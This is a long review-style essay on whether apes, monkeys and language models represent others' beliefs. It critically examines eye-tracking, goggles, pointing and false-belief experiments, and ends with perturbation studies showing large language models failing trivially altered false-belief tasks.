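In the introductory scene, which did not require toddlers to think about a false belief, only 54 percent of the 90 who had paid enough attention looked in the correct place. If the film does not get toddlers to predict what the woman will do, where they look is not evidence of how they would predict it. Kampis and colleagues therefore left open whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, but concluded that this experiment should no longer count as evidence that they do.

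Even adults' looks can be a misleading guide to what they predict. Kampis and colleagues describe an experiment by Lu Wang and Alan Leslie in which adults and young children looked where a mistaken person would search if the object had left the scene, but not if it was still there in the other hiding place. Adults know that a mistaken person will go to the wrong place, so their looks must have reflected something besides their predictions.

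A much larger project, ManyBabies 2, used new films made to be more appealing and began with the easier distinction between knowledge and ignorance. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months old. The adults' looks clearly differed according to whether the character knew where to go. The toddlers' looks did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated where a character with a goal would go. Zimmer (2025), a contributor to the project, also found such anticipation in toddlers watching over webcams, in a related study in the doctoral thesis *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Toddlers therefore seem to predict what will happen in the films, but either they do not take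 the character's ignorance into account or their looks do not show that they do.

None of this directly contradicts the ape results, as Kampis and colleagues note. The apes watched different films, designed to hold their attention, and the adults in ManyBabies 2 show that looks can reveal sensitivity to what someone knows. An unreliable measure is also more likely to miss a real ability than to show one that isn't there. But when many small experiments use an unreliable measure, some will produce a striking result by luck, and journals tend to publish those. The 2007 result looked convincing with 20 toddlers and disappeared with 49. The two ape experiments rest on 30 and 22 first looks. The human results also weaken the argument that apes and infants pass the same test and therefore share an ability, because it is no longer clear that infants pass.

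The obvious remedy would be for another laboratory to show the films to other apes. Kampis and colleagues listed versions of the test that had worked in other species, citing one experiment with macaques and two with apes, the 2016 one and a 2019 study with barriers. Krupenye, Kano and their collaborators carried out both ape experiments, so neither is an independent replication. The studies also share animals. Twenty of the 34 apes in the first helping experiment took part in the 2016 study, as did 26 of the 43 that watched the shapes.

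## Tests that rely on the subject's own experience of seeing

An ape watching the King Kong films can tell what the man has missed by noticing when he leaves, which is why the rule that agents search where they last saw something fits the results well. Psychologists have also designed tests in which a person's behavior doesn't show whether he can see through an object. The subject has to work that out from its own experience of trying to look through the same object.

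### The logic of the goggles test

Heyes proposed the best-known test of this kind for chimpanzees in 1998, drawing on several earlier suggestions and on a 1975 study of infants by M. S. Novey, a doctoral student at Harvard. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles, one with a red rim and one with a blue rim. From the outside, the pairs differ only in rim color, but the chimpanzee can see through only one of them.

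The chimpanzee then learns a game in which someone hides food in one of four containers while one trainer watches and another is out of the room. Both trainers point to a container, and the chimpanzee earns a reward by following the one who watched. On occasional test trials, both trainers stay in the room and put on goggles while someone hides the food. If the chimpanzee understands seeing, it should follow the trainer wearing the pair that it could see through.

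The chimpanzee would never see anyone else wearing goggles until the test trials. Its rewards on those trials would not depend on which trainer it followed, so feedback could not teach it the answer. The red pair would be opaque for half of the animals and the blue pair for the other half, in case chimpanzees prefer one of the colors. Povinelli and Vonk later simplified the test so that the chimpanzee would beg for food from one of two people wearing goggles.

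The goggles test challenges the skeptics' premise that for every inference a mind-reader makes, some behavior rule yields the same prediction directly from the same cues. The trainers differ visibly only in the color of their goggles' rims. One can write a rule such as "follow people with blue rims", but the chimpanzee has had no chance to learn it and evolution cannot have supplied it. The test therefore seemed to escape the objection that Povinelli and Vonk had raised to earlier experiments.

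### Masks and box lids

The first results with chimpanzees were negative. Vonk and Povinelli used buckets with visors instead of goggles, and their chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from the person who could see out. Infants did better in a 2008 experiment. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks gave 18-month-olds either an ordinary blindfold or a trick one that looked the same but was easy to see through. When an adult then put on the blindfold and turned toward an object, the infants who had tried the trick blindfold followed her gaze more than those who had tried the ordinary one.

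*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) adapted this test for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The masks were shaped like hand mirrors, and some were opaque while others were made of fly screen that was transparent only from close up. Each chimpanzee spent eight minutes looking at toys and fruit with one kind of mask in front of its eyes. The experimenter then held a mask over her own face and turned toward a camera on one side. The chimpanzees looked at that camera on about 60 percent of trials and at the opposite one on about 33 percent, whichever mask they had tried.

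In an earlier study, chimpanzees followed a person's gaze on about 60 percent of trials when she looked through a window and about 30 percent when she faced an opaque barrier. The Ugandan chimpanzees therefore treated both masks like windows. Karg and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees follow gaze too automatically for the test to work, since a quick glance takes them no effort. Chimpanzees also rarely see anyone with a flat barrier right against the face.

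The same researchers then ran a second experiment in which the chimpanzee lost food if it chose the wrong box. The experimenter sat between two boxes, each containing a piece of banana that the chimpanzee could reach through a trap door. If she could see its hand in the box, she pulled the food away. In the most important condition, one box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of fly screen. Before each choice, she opened the lids and showed the chimpanzee a peanut through the screen. When closed, both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. She kept her body centered and looked down, so her posture didn't indicate which box she could see into.

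Eighteen chimpanzees made 24 choices each in this condition. They chose the opaque box slightly more often than chance (P = 0.036), and they also did so when the other lid was transparent (P = 0.020). Karg and colleagues put the preference at about 56 percent, which is 13 or 14 choices out of 24 instead of the 12 expected by chance. The preference did not grow during testing, so there was no sign that the chimpanzees were learning from the outcomes of their choices. When the experimenter left the room before they chose, they had no reliable preference.

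That last comparison leaves a gap because the control without a competitor offered a choice between an opaque lid and a transparent one. Karg and colleagues did not test whether chimpanzees would also favor an opaque lid over a screen when no competitor was present. The lid and screen looked alike when closed, so a dislike of the screen would have to come from remembering how it looked when open. This is not especially likely, but the effect was two trials in 24, so even a weak dislike could explain it.

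The individual scores are also less encouraging than the averages. Ten chimpanzees chose the opaque box more than half the time when the other lid was a screen, and ten did so when it was transparent. Only six did both, and we would expect between five and six if success in one condition were unrelated to success in the other. Because the preference was so small, most individual scores are noise, so this overlap does not show that the two successes had different causes. But it also does not support the idea that some chimpanzees understood what the experimenter could see and used that understanding in both conditions.

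### The barrier in the film

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), built the goggles test into a new King Kong film. They tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans), randomly assigning 23 to experience an opaque barrier and 24 a translucent one. Both barriers were wheeled frames covered with white cloth and decorated with red and green tinsel. They looked identical from a distance, but the apes could see through the translucent one up close.

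For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape various objects and pieces of food beside the barrier and then behind it. On the day of the test, the ape had another minute or two with the barrier and then watched the film, which was the same for both groups:

1. The man brings in the barrier, which looks opaque on the screen.
2. King Kong hides an object in one of two boxes while the man watches.
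3. The man scuttles behind the barrier, with his legs still showing.
4. King Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away altogether.
5. The man comes out and reaches toward a point between the boxes for six seconds.

An ape that knows from experience that the barrier is opaque should think the man missed the fourth step and expect him to search the first box, the target. An ape that knows from experience that it is translucent should think he saw the object go, and has no reason to expect him to search either box.

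The researchers measured which box each ape looked at first and how long it looked at each. They scored looking time by subtracting the time spent on the other box from the time spent on the target, then dividing by the total time spent on both. An ape that looked at the target for three seconds and at the other box for one would score (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and an ape with no preference would score zero.

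Only 30 apes looked at either box during the reach, 13 in the opaque group and 17 in the translucent group. The opaque group showed a significantly stronger bias toward the target in looking time than the translucent group did (P = 0.033). In separate analyses, the opaque group reliably preferred the target (P = 0.019) and the translucent group had no clear preference (P = 0.42). The two groups' first looks did not differ significantly (P = 0.46).

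The lack of a difference in first looks is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because so few apes provided a first look that the experiment was likely to miss a real difference. If the opaque group had done as well as the apes in the 2016 box film, with 10 of 13 looking first at the target, and the translucent group had split 9 to 8, Fisher's exact test would still have given P of about 0.26.

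The positive result is fragile too. Testing two measures gives up to a 10 percent chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck. The usual correction halves the threshold to 0.025, and the result's p-value of 0.033 does not meet it. Kano and colleagues point out that looking time has also been the more consistent measure in several studies of humans, perhaps because it draws on the whole six seconds. That is a reasonable argument for using it, but the 2016 study drew its main conclusion from first looks, so it is fair to ask which measure would have counted if the results had been reversed.

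The researchers also changed the experiment during the study. They first considered giving every ape both kinds of barrier, and the apes at one of the three sites began with black ones. Because one chimpanzee was afraid of the black barrier and the translucent version was hard to see through, the researchers switched to white barriers and analyzed only the trials that used them. These were good reasons, and the apes that had seen the black barriers did not perform significantly differently from the rest. Still, with 30 usable apes and a P value of 0.033, even a sensible change could affect whether a result counts as significant.

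The opaque group's preference has some independent support, since apes had also looked longer at the target in the matching version of the 2016 film. Most of the apes had taken part in the 2016 study, but the preference remained when the researchers excluded those that had seen the matching version. The difference between the groups was new in 2019, and only the comparison with P = 0.033 supports it. The University of St Andrews announced the study under the headline *Apes possess human-like "theory of mind"*, which is worded much more confidently than the article.

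If the difference is real, it rules out some explanations that the earlier films left open. Both groups saw the man's green shirt disappear and return at the same moments, so the reminder that Heyes had proposed should have affected them equally. Heyes had also criticized a similar experiment with infants, arguing that infants who had worn a trick blindfold might have been less distracted by the blindfold in the film and so more likely to notice the toy being taken away. Kano and colleagues checked for a similar difference in attention among the apes and found that one group looked at the barrier and the boxes for about as long as the other did during each event.

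### A rule about lines of sight

In a commentary printed with Heyes's article, Gergely Csibra identified a logical flaw in her proposal, and Lurz and Perner later made similar objections. An ape may learn from its own experience only whether a barrier blocks a line of sight. It can then apply a rule it already has, that people search for things in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight. It can do this without attributing any experience to the man.

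The chimpanzee's lack of past experience with the goggles therefore helps less than it first seemed to. Although the chimpanzee cannot have a rule about blue rims, it may have a general rule about obstacles, and it learns from its time with the goggles which pair is an obstacle. If general categories apply to unfamiliar barriers, as Povinelli had argued, they apply to new goggles too.

Kano and colleagues reply that the simple rule about where agents last saw things cannot alone explain the results, since the two groups expected different things after watching identical actions. A skeptic has to add to the rule what the ape learned about the barrier. Kano and colleagues also borrow Meltzoff and Brooks's point that the subject is "learning a psychological affordance", meaning that it learns from its own experience what the barrier allows a viewer to do and applies this to someone else. They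 still accept that the line-of-sight explanation needs further tests.

An animal can apply what it has learned from its own experience to others without mind-reading. An ape that has felt a branch give way may expect the branch to give way under another ape, without thinking about what falling is like for the other. It only needs to know that the branch is weak. The skeptic says that an ape could likewise learn a fact about the barrier and apply it to others without thinking about what they see.

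However, the materials in these experiments make that harder to maintain. In the film, the barrier looks opaque from where the ape sits. If the ape expects the man to see through the barrier, it must take into account that he is close to it. The screen lid likewise looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side and transparent from the experimenter's. A straight line through the cloth or screen is the same in both directions, so whether it is "clear" depends on the viewer's position. Karg and colleagues similarly point out that a chimpanzee may have to imagine how the screen looks from the competitor's side, which differs from how it looks to the chimpanzee.

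So a skeptic has to credit the ape with a rule about what is visible from a given position. Such a rule is much closer to a concept of seeing than a rule about a line between eyes and food, but Csibra would still say that it falls short. He counts seeing as a mental concept only if it refers to "an epistemic relation between a mind and an object". An ape might know what is visible from the man's position, and use that to predict what he will do, without having the idea that he comes to know anything. The goggles test cannot rule this out, and it is unclear what further behavior would.

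### When things look different from how they are

Lurz accepted the objection to the goggles test and turned to illusions, because a prediction based on a clear line of sight would then be wrong. If an animal sees a yellow banana as orange, its behavior will depend on how the banana looks to it, and an observer can't infer that from the direction of its eyes.

In the experiment Buckner describes, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee first learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake, and the subordinate sees that the dominant ignores the orange ones. The subordinate alone then learns, with toys and never with bananas, that yellow objects look orange behind a transparent red barrier and that a clear barrier doesn't change their color. In the test, a yellow banana lies behind a red barrier and an orange one behind a clear barrier, both on the subordinate's side.

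The two hypotheses finally predict different results in this test. A subordinate that understands how things look to others should go for the yellow banana, because the dominant will think it is fake. A subordinate that relies on line of gaze should expect the dominant to go for it, since dominants always go for yellow bananas in their line of gaze.

Buckner argues that Lurz left the barrier's color out of the complementary behavior-reading hypothesis. A mind-reader uses that color, along with the line of gaze, to work out how the banana looks, so the behavior-reading hypothesis should include it too. While playing with the toys, the subordinate could learn to treat a yellow object behind a red barrier as equivalent to an orange object in plain view. It already knows that dominants ignore orange bananas, so it would expect the dominant to ignore a yellow banana behind a red barrier. The subordinate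 would then make the same prediction as a mind-reader without considering how things look to the dominant.

In a review of Lurz's book in American Scientist (2012), the philosopher Colin Allen noted that Lurz did not claim to exclude every behavior-reading hypothesis, only the one that matches a particular mind-reading hypothesis. If Buckner is right, the test does not exclude even that one. The skeptic must still credit the chimpanzee with a more elaborate ability, since the animal has to group situations that look different and then extend the grouping to a new object and another individual. Allen also suspected that most experimenters would find the designs too complicated to spend money on.

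Lurz and Krachun proposed another version in 2011, which Danón defends in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* (2016). A chimpanzee and a human competitor take turns choosing between a large grape and a small one in glass containers, and the human always takes the large one when he goes first. The experimenter then switches to containers that distort size. While only the chimpanzee is watching, she puts the large grape in a container that makes it look small and the small grape in one that makes it look large. When a bell signals the competitor's turn, the chimpanzee's gaze indicates what it expects him to choose.

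| What the chimpanzee goes by | Expects the competitor to choose | Chooses for itself |
|---|---|---|
| How the grapes look to him, and how big they really are | The small grape that looks large | The large grape that looks small |
| Only how the grapes look | The small grape that looks large | The small grape that looks large |
| Only how big the grapes really are | The large grape that looks small | The large grape that looks small |

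Andrews objected that a chimpanzee could produce the pattern in the first row without mind-reading, by learning in training that the competitor takes the grape that looks large. Danón answers that a chimpanzee using this rule in the test is already distinguishing appearance from reality and applying the distinction to someone else. But each grape looks the same to the chimpanzee as it does to the competitor. The chimpanzee could therefore expect the competitor to take whichever grape looks larger to the chimpanzee itself, and use its memory of the real sizes only for its own choice. Roche had warned about rival explanations of this kind. A test could exclude this one only if the grapes looked different to the competitor than to the chimpanzee.

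### Gestures in a mirror

Lurz, Krachun and colleagues later found a simpler way to separate seeing from a direct line of gaze. In *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors* (2017), they report that chimpanzees made significantly more visual gestures toward a person when she could see them than when she could not, even if her head was turned away and she could see them only in a mirror. The researchers suggest that the chimpanzees knew from their own experience that looking into a mirror reveals what is behind the viewer, and inferred that the person could see them the same way.

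An account by Brooklyn College (2019), where Lurz teaches, goes further by saying that chimpanzees gesture "when and only when" someone sees them. A significant difference in how often they gesture does not show that. In the comparisons the account describes, the person could see the chimpanzee when facing it or looking at it in the mirror, but not in the conditions with the mirror "away" or with a picture of a face.

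Kano and colleagues cite the mirror study as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation of their own results. The study does count against any rule limited to straight lines from the eyes. But light travels the same path in both directions, so whenever a person can see a chimpanzee's eyes in a mirror, the chimpanzee can see the person's eyes. The chimpanzee may therefore gesture because it sees a face looking at it, without working out anything about mirrors. The picture was a useful check on this, since the chimpanzees did not treat it like a person who could see them. But a picture does not blink or move, and chimpanzees have presumably learned that only living faces respond. A one-way mirror would be a better check, because the person could watch the chimpanzee without the chimpanzee seeing a face.

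## Positions between behavior-reading and attributing beliefs

Apes have looked toward the place where a mistaken man would search, but they usually fail when they have to use someone's mistake to choose a container. Several researchers think that animals with these mixed results represent something about other minds that is simpler than a belief. Their proposals differ in what an ape should expect of someone who is ignorant or mistaken, so experiments can distinguish at least some of them.

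### Registering where an object is

According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly asked how a creature with very few concepts could track what others perceive, know and believe without representing beliefs as such. Their answer is a minimal theory of mind, which replaces seeing and believing with two simpler relations. An agent *encounters* an object when it is within the agent's field, which depends on factors such as distance, lighting, barriers and where the agent is facing. An agent *registers* an object at a place if the agent last encountered it there.

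An observer can use two principles to predict behavior from registration. The first is that an agent can succeed in acting on an object only if it registers the object where it really is. The second is that an agent will act as though the object is where the agent registers it, even if the object has since moved. An ape that uses these principles will expect the man in the King Kong film to search the box where he last encountered the stone, without needing the idea that he takes something to be true.

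Registration closely resembles the behavior rule that agents search where they last saw an object. It differs in being an intervening variable like Whiten's, so a skeptic can again reply that a category of behavior would explain the same results. But the proposal also predicts a particular kind of failure, which researchers can look for.

Registration relates an agent to an object regardless of how the agent thinks of it. An animal with only a minimal theory of mind should therefore mispredict what an agent will do when the agent is mistaken about what an object is. Suppose a man wants a white toy and doesn't know that its other side is black. He sees the white side as the toy goes into one box. The toy then turns around inside the box and moves to a second box with only its black side facing him. He should conclude that a black toy has moved and that the white one is still in the first box.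 An ape that can see both sides but relies on registration will expect him to search the second box, because he last encountered the toy there.

### Awareness that switches off

In 2016 the psychologists Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed that nonhuman primates use a relation even simpler than registration. On their account, a monkey links another agent to a piece of information that the monkey itself takes to be true, such as the location of a lemon. This link, called an awareness relation, is either present or absent. If the lemon moves while the agent can't see it, the link disappears, and the monkey has no expectation about where the agent will search. Registration would instead preserve the old location.

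This would explain an odd result from 2008, in which chimpanzees treated a competitor as uninformed even when the experimenter had only lifted the banana and put it back in the same place. *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?* (Horschler, Santos and MacLean, 2019) tested the idea on free-ranging rhesus macaques. A man watched a plastic lemon slide into one of two boxes, then raised a screen that blocked his view. For some monkeys, the lemon slid out and back into the same box. For others, the box flipped open and shut, showing the lemon without moving it. The man then lowered the screen, reached into the correct or the incorrect box and held still for ten seconds. Each monkey saw only one of these endings, and the researchers treated longer looking as a sign of surprise. They tested 144 monkeys, then another 199 with an apple instead of the lemon and the directions of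 movement reversed.

| What happened behind the screen | Looking time, wrong box | Looking time, right box | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit moved, first experiment | 3.54 s | 3.64 s | 0.68 |
| Box moved, first experiment | 3.19 s | 2.32 s | 0.04 |
| Fruit moved, second experiment | 3.63 s | 3.62 s | 0.60 |
| Box moved, second experiment | 3.65 s | 2.36 s | <0.001 |

The man knew where the fruit was in every case, but the monkeys seemed to expect him to find it only if the fruit had stayed still. The direct comparison between the two kinds of movement was significant in the second experiment (P = 0.04) but not in the first (P = 0.32).

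If monkeys used registration, or the rule about where agents last saw things, they should have expected the man to choose the right box in both conditions, so the result counts against both explanations. But it fits another behavior rule, Povinelli and Vonk's rule about who was facing the food when it reached its present place, because the man could not see the fruit return to its box.

There are also two reasons to doubt that the monkeys had no expectation when the fruit moved. First, seeing the fruit come out again may have interested them enough to keep them looking whatever the man did, which would hide any surprise at a wrong reach. Second, Horschler and colleagues note that four- to six-year-old children who pass false-belief tasks can fail a similar task, in which someone removes an object and puts it back while its owner is away. One explanation is that the children suspect a trick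 question. Monkeys watching a silent reach probably don't, but the comparison shows that failing this kind of test does not prove that an animal cannot represent beliefs.

### Taking on someone else's belief

People sometimes predict what others will do by simulation. To guess where a man will look for his keys, someone can pretend that the keys are still where he left them and notice where she would look. An ape might do something like this automatically. It would briefly take on the other's belief and use its own decision-making to predict what the other will do, without representing that the other has a belief.

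When an ape simulates another individual's belief, that belief might also affect the ape's own behavior. Psychologists call this altercentric influence. Unlike the other accounts, the simulation account therefore predicts that an ape that knows where food is will search a little closer to where a mistaken bystander thinks it is.

Lurz, Krachun and colleagues (2022) tested 40 adult chimpanzees in *Do Chimpanzees Predict Others' Behavior by Simulating Their Beliefs?* Each chimpanzee watched food being buried in a long trough and then moved 43 centimeters away. A bystander either watched the move or missed it. The chimpanzees searched closer to the old spot when the bystander had missed the move, although the effect was small.

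Padberg's Leipzig doctoral thesis, *Early socio-cognitive development in non-human great apes*, reports repeating the experiment with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, including infants. Each ape had one trial of each kind, and Padberg measured where its first finger crossed into the trough. The apes reached 4.45 centimeters closer to the old spot when the bystander was mistaken. The analysis gave a 96 percent probability that the true difference was in this direction, but the 95 percent interval, from −0.38 to 6.68 centimeters, just includes zero.

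Padberg also concludes that the influence is strongest in infants and declines with age, as it seems to in humans. The difference was about 9 centimeters in infants, 1 in juveniles and 3 in adults, so it was largest in infants but did not decline steadily with age. The thesis also reports the same interval for infants as for adults, and that interval does not contain the estimate for infants, so the precision of the infant result is unclear.

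A simpler explanation is that the bystander's attention makes a spot easier to remember. He looked at both spots when he watched the move, but drew attention only to the old one when he missed it. Padberg acknowledges this difference. The ape could then be drawn to reach for the old spot without taking on anyone's belief. Both spots were also near the ends of the trough, so an ape that remembered the new spot poorly would tend to err toward the old one. A better test would have the bystander give both spots equal attention in every condition.

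The first study in *Great apes’ understanding of others’ beliefs in two manual search tasks* found no altercentric influence, meaning that another person's belief did not affect where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans searched. A comparable experiment had found such an effect in 14-month-old infants. The second study found tentative evidence that apes used a person's belief to predict what she would do. If both results are right, apes can sometimes predict from a belief without showing the altercentric influence that simulation was supposed to cause.

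### Three bonobos and a helpful partner

A chimpanzee competing for food needs only to avoid the food its rival knows about. If the rival doesn't know about a piece of food, the chimpanzee can act as it would if the rival were irrelevant. The food-competition results are therefore compatible with chimpanzees representing only awareness relations. To find out whether apes also represent ignorance, researchers need a task in which someone's ignorance gives the ape a reason to act. Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when their companions haven't seen it, but fear or the companions' behavior might explain that.

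In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos: Nyota, Teco and Kanzi, who was already famous for communicating with symbols. A bonobo sat across a table from a human partner while a second person hid food under one of three cups. In the training trials, the partner watched the hiding and then always lifted the cup with the food, so the bonobo got the food without having to point.

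In the test trials, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups during the hiding. It was either opaque or had a window he could watch through. The second person then removed the barrier, and the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and wondered aloud where the food was. He did this whether or not he knew, so the bonobo could not tell from his behavior after the hiding. Each bonobo had 24 trials with each barrier, mixed in with more training trials.

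The bonobos pointed more often (P = 0.004) and sooner (P = 0.005) when the partner had not seen the hiding. The odds of pointing when the partner had seen it were 0.29 times the odds when the partner had not (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.67). A bonobo that pointed on half of the trials with an ignorant partner would therefore point on about 22 percent of the trials with a knowledgeable one. The bonobos usually pointed at the right cup. Nyota, the only one also tested without a partner, pointed less when nobody was there.

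Three animals are enough to show that some bonobos can do this, but not how common the ability is. The experiment also does not solve the logical problem, because a bonobo could follow the rule of pointing whenever something blocked the partner's view of the hiding. Townrow and Krupenye acknowledge that this view was a cue available for "mindreading (or behavior-reading)". The published objections concern where such a rule might come from, and whether even a mind-reading bonobo would need to represent the partner's ignorance.

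Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, argues that the bonobos had learned from rewards. Training had taught them that they didn't need to point when the partner watched the food being hidden. With the opaque barrier, the partner had to guess among three cups, so a bonobo that didn't point would get food only about a third of the time. Alternatively, the bonobos may have learned long before that pointing at food gets people to hand it over, and stopped pointing only where training had taught them it was unnecessary.

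Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, which counts against the second of these suggestions but not the other two. However, the window barrier and the ten-second wait were also new to the bonobos. To treat the window trials like training, the bonobos had to notice that the partner could still watch, unless the opaque barrier simply looked stranger to them. Reward learning may therefore explain why they cared about what the partner could see, but they still took account of it.

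Tauzin also cites contrary results from larger samples. The most relevant experiment, in *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes* (Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues, 2020), tested 19 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans. Someone hid a grape under one cup and a piece of carrot under another, with one cup behind the other, and left. Then either the same person or someone who had not seen the hiding came in. Pointing straight ahead could indicate the front cup, so an ape that wanted a grape from the rear cup had to point from the side to be clear. The apes pointed from the side on about 13 percent of trials when the grape was at the back and 4 percent when it was at the front. Who came in made no detectable difference to this (P = 0.53).

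This is weaker evidence against the bonobo result than one would expect from the sample sizes. The apes rarely pointed from the side, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The person who had hidden the food also needed to know which piece the ape was requesting, so a clear point was useful in both cases. The apes also had to adjust how they pointed, which may be harder than deciding whether to point.

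### Does pointing show that apes represent ignorance?

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence their partner but see no need to credit them with representing his ignorance. They compare the bonobos to a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. When a stranger walks by, the prisoner will bang on the window and point at the key without any idea what the stranger knows. A bonobo that represents only awareness relations would behave similarly. If the partner saw the hiding, the bonobo expects him to lift the right cup and has little reason to point. If he didn't, the bonobo has no idea what he will do, so it points.

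Townrow and Krupenye had tried to rule out an explanation of this kind. They argued that the bonobos rarely pointed in training trials, so they were not suppressing a habit of pointing when they noticed that the partner was informed. But the partner had watched the hiding in those trials too, so Royka and Santos would also expect little pointing there.

Townrow and Krupenye (2025) suggest in *Reply to Royka and Santos* that the bonobos may have pointed because they predicted that the partner was unlikely to find the food. They consider this the best fit with other evidence that apes track beliefs, but they agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out the alternative. That evidence includes the King Kong films, the helping task and the trough, so it adds only modest support. They also allow for differences between species. Monkeys might have only awareness relations, apes might also track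 ignorance and simple beliefs, and humans alone might understand beliefs about what an object is.

Both sides want tests of what apes expect an ignorant person to do. Royka and Santos suggest checking whether an ape expects such a person to look for information, or is surprised when the person finds a reward hidden in one of 50 places on the first try. An experimenter could measure the expectations of one group of apes in three scenes: the fruit that leaves its box and returns unseen, the lucky first guess, and the toy with two colors.

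| What the ape uses | Fruit returns unseen: where will he search? | Lucky first guess: surprising? | Two-colored toy: where will he search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution of beliefs | Right box | Yes | First box |
| Minimal theory of mind | Right box | Yes | Second box |
| Awareness relations | No expectation | No | Second box |
| Simulation | Right box | No | First box, if the ape can imagine his view |
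| Rule: people search where they last saw a thing | Right box | No | Second box |
| Rule: people find food if they were facing it when it reached its present place | No expectation | No | Second box |

The man's guess should surprise an ape with a minimal theory of mind because he succeeds without having registered the reward. An ape that simulates should have no particular expectation because the man has no belief for it to take on. In the third scene, an ape that expects him to search the second box may understand false beliefs but fail to realize that he sees only one side of the toy. The experimenter would need to check separately whether the ape can work that out.

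These scenes could show that apes represent more than awareness, or less than belief. They would not distinguish awareness relations from the last rule in the table, because both make the same prediction in every scene. A minimal theory of mind differs from the rule about where people last saw things only in the second scene, and a skeptic could remove that difference by adding to the rule that people who haven't seen where something went usually open several boxes before they find it.

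## The same argument applied to language models' test scores

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. If the story of Sally's chocolate breaks off at "Sally will look for it in the", a model that gives "basket" the highest probability has correctly predicted what a mistaken person will do. The model may have represented Sally's belief. The rival text-regularity explanation is that a model answers questions about mental states from patterns in its training text, without a general model of minds. When a character in a story puts something away, leaves, and doesn't see it moved, the next words usually describe the character looking in the old place.

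Lurz's method for building a rival hypothesis also works for language models. Suppose phrases such as "while she is away" lead the model to represent Sally as unaware of the move, and this representation leads it to answer "basket". Under the rival hypothesis, the model has no such representation and goes directly from those phrases to "basket", following a regularity in text. Both hypotheses predict the same answer, so a correct answer cannot be evidence for one over the other.

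In some ways the skeptic's case is stronger for models than for apes. No ape had seen the King Kong films before the experiment, but a model may have been trained on many descriptions of the Sally-Anne task, including the right answer. The skeptics' argument about apes also began from the premise that nobody can observe another's mental states. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), the philosopher Tiehen points out that the words for those states are observable in text. In a sentence about Joanna crying because she is in pain, the word "pain" is as easy to see as "crying". A model can therefore learn which words accompany "pain" or "believes" without inferring anything hidden.

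Language models are also easier to test repeatedly than apes. An ape remembers earlier trials and may need weeks of training, whereas a model can start every story afresh. An experimenter can change one word, present the story again, and repeat this thousands of times. This can eliminate many narrower regularities, but not the complementary regularity, which uses every cue a mind-reader would use.

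### The popcorn in the transparent bag

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could pass false-belief tests. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 100 percent probability that she would see popcorn if she opened the bag, and a 99 percent probability that she believed it held chocolate. Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds. He later used forty tasks written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). GPT-4, tested in June 2023, solved 75 percent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do.

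Kosinski argued that either these models have a theory of mind, or the tests that psychologists have long given to children do not measure one. He preferred to accept that the models have one.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that the character was no longer mistaken, then gave them to GPT-3.5 in the same way. In the best-known alteration the bag is transparent plastic. Sam can see the popcorn, so the label should not mislead her. The model completed one sentence about what Sam believes and another about what she loves eating, now that she is delighted with her find:

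| Bag | Sentence to complete | Popcorn | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | She believes the bag is full of | 0% | 99% |
| Ordinary | She loves eating | 14% | 82% |
| Transparent | She believes the bag is full of | 0% | 95% |
| Transparent | She loves eating | 58% | 36% |

The transparent plastic changed the answer about eating but barely affected the answer about belief. If a single representation of what Sam believes had guided both answers, both should have changed. Ullman had at first reported that the model favored chocolate in the last row as well. He traced the discrepancy to an extra space before one sentence of the story, which made chocolate the more likely word even though it has no bearing on what Sam thinks.

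GPT-3.5 also gave the wrong answer about belief in seven other altered stories. In one, Sam cannot read. In another, she filled the bag and wrote the misleading label herself. In a third, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and then goes out too, and later both men come back. The model assigned a 99 percent probability to Mark thinking that the cat is in the basket, though Mark had moved it.

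Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. A program that correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply, even though it got 99 percent right.

### Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues built a larger test from Ullman's alterations. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. On the original stories about moved objects, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 97.5 percent of the belief questions correctly. It got none right when the container was transparent or when the object was on the container instead of in it. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7 percent with transparent containers and 71.4 percent with objects on top.

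So the newer model did better on the standard story and worse on variations of it, as one would expect if further training had strengthened a link between stories with this structure and the original hiding place. The set had only 73 examples about moved objects, so each percentage is based on few questions, but a fall to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

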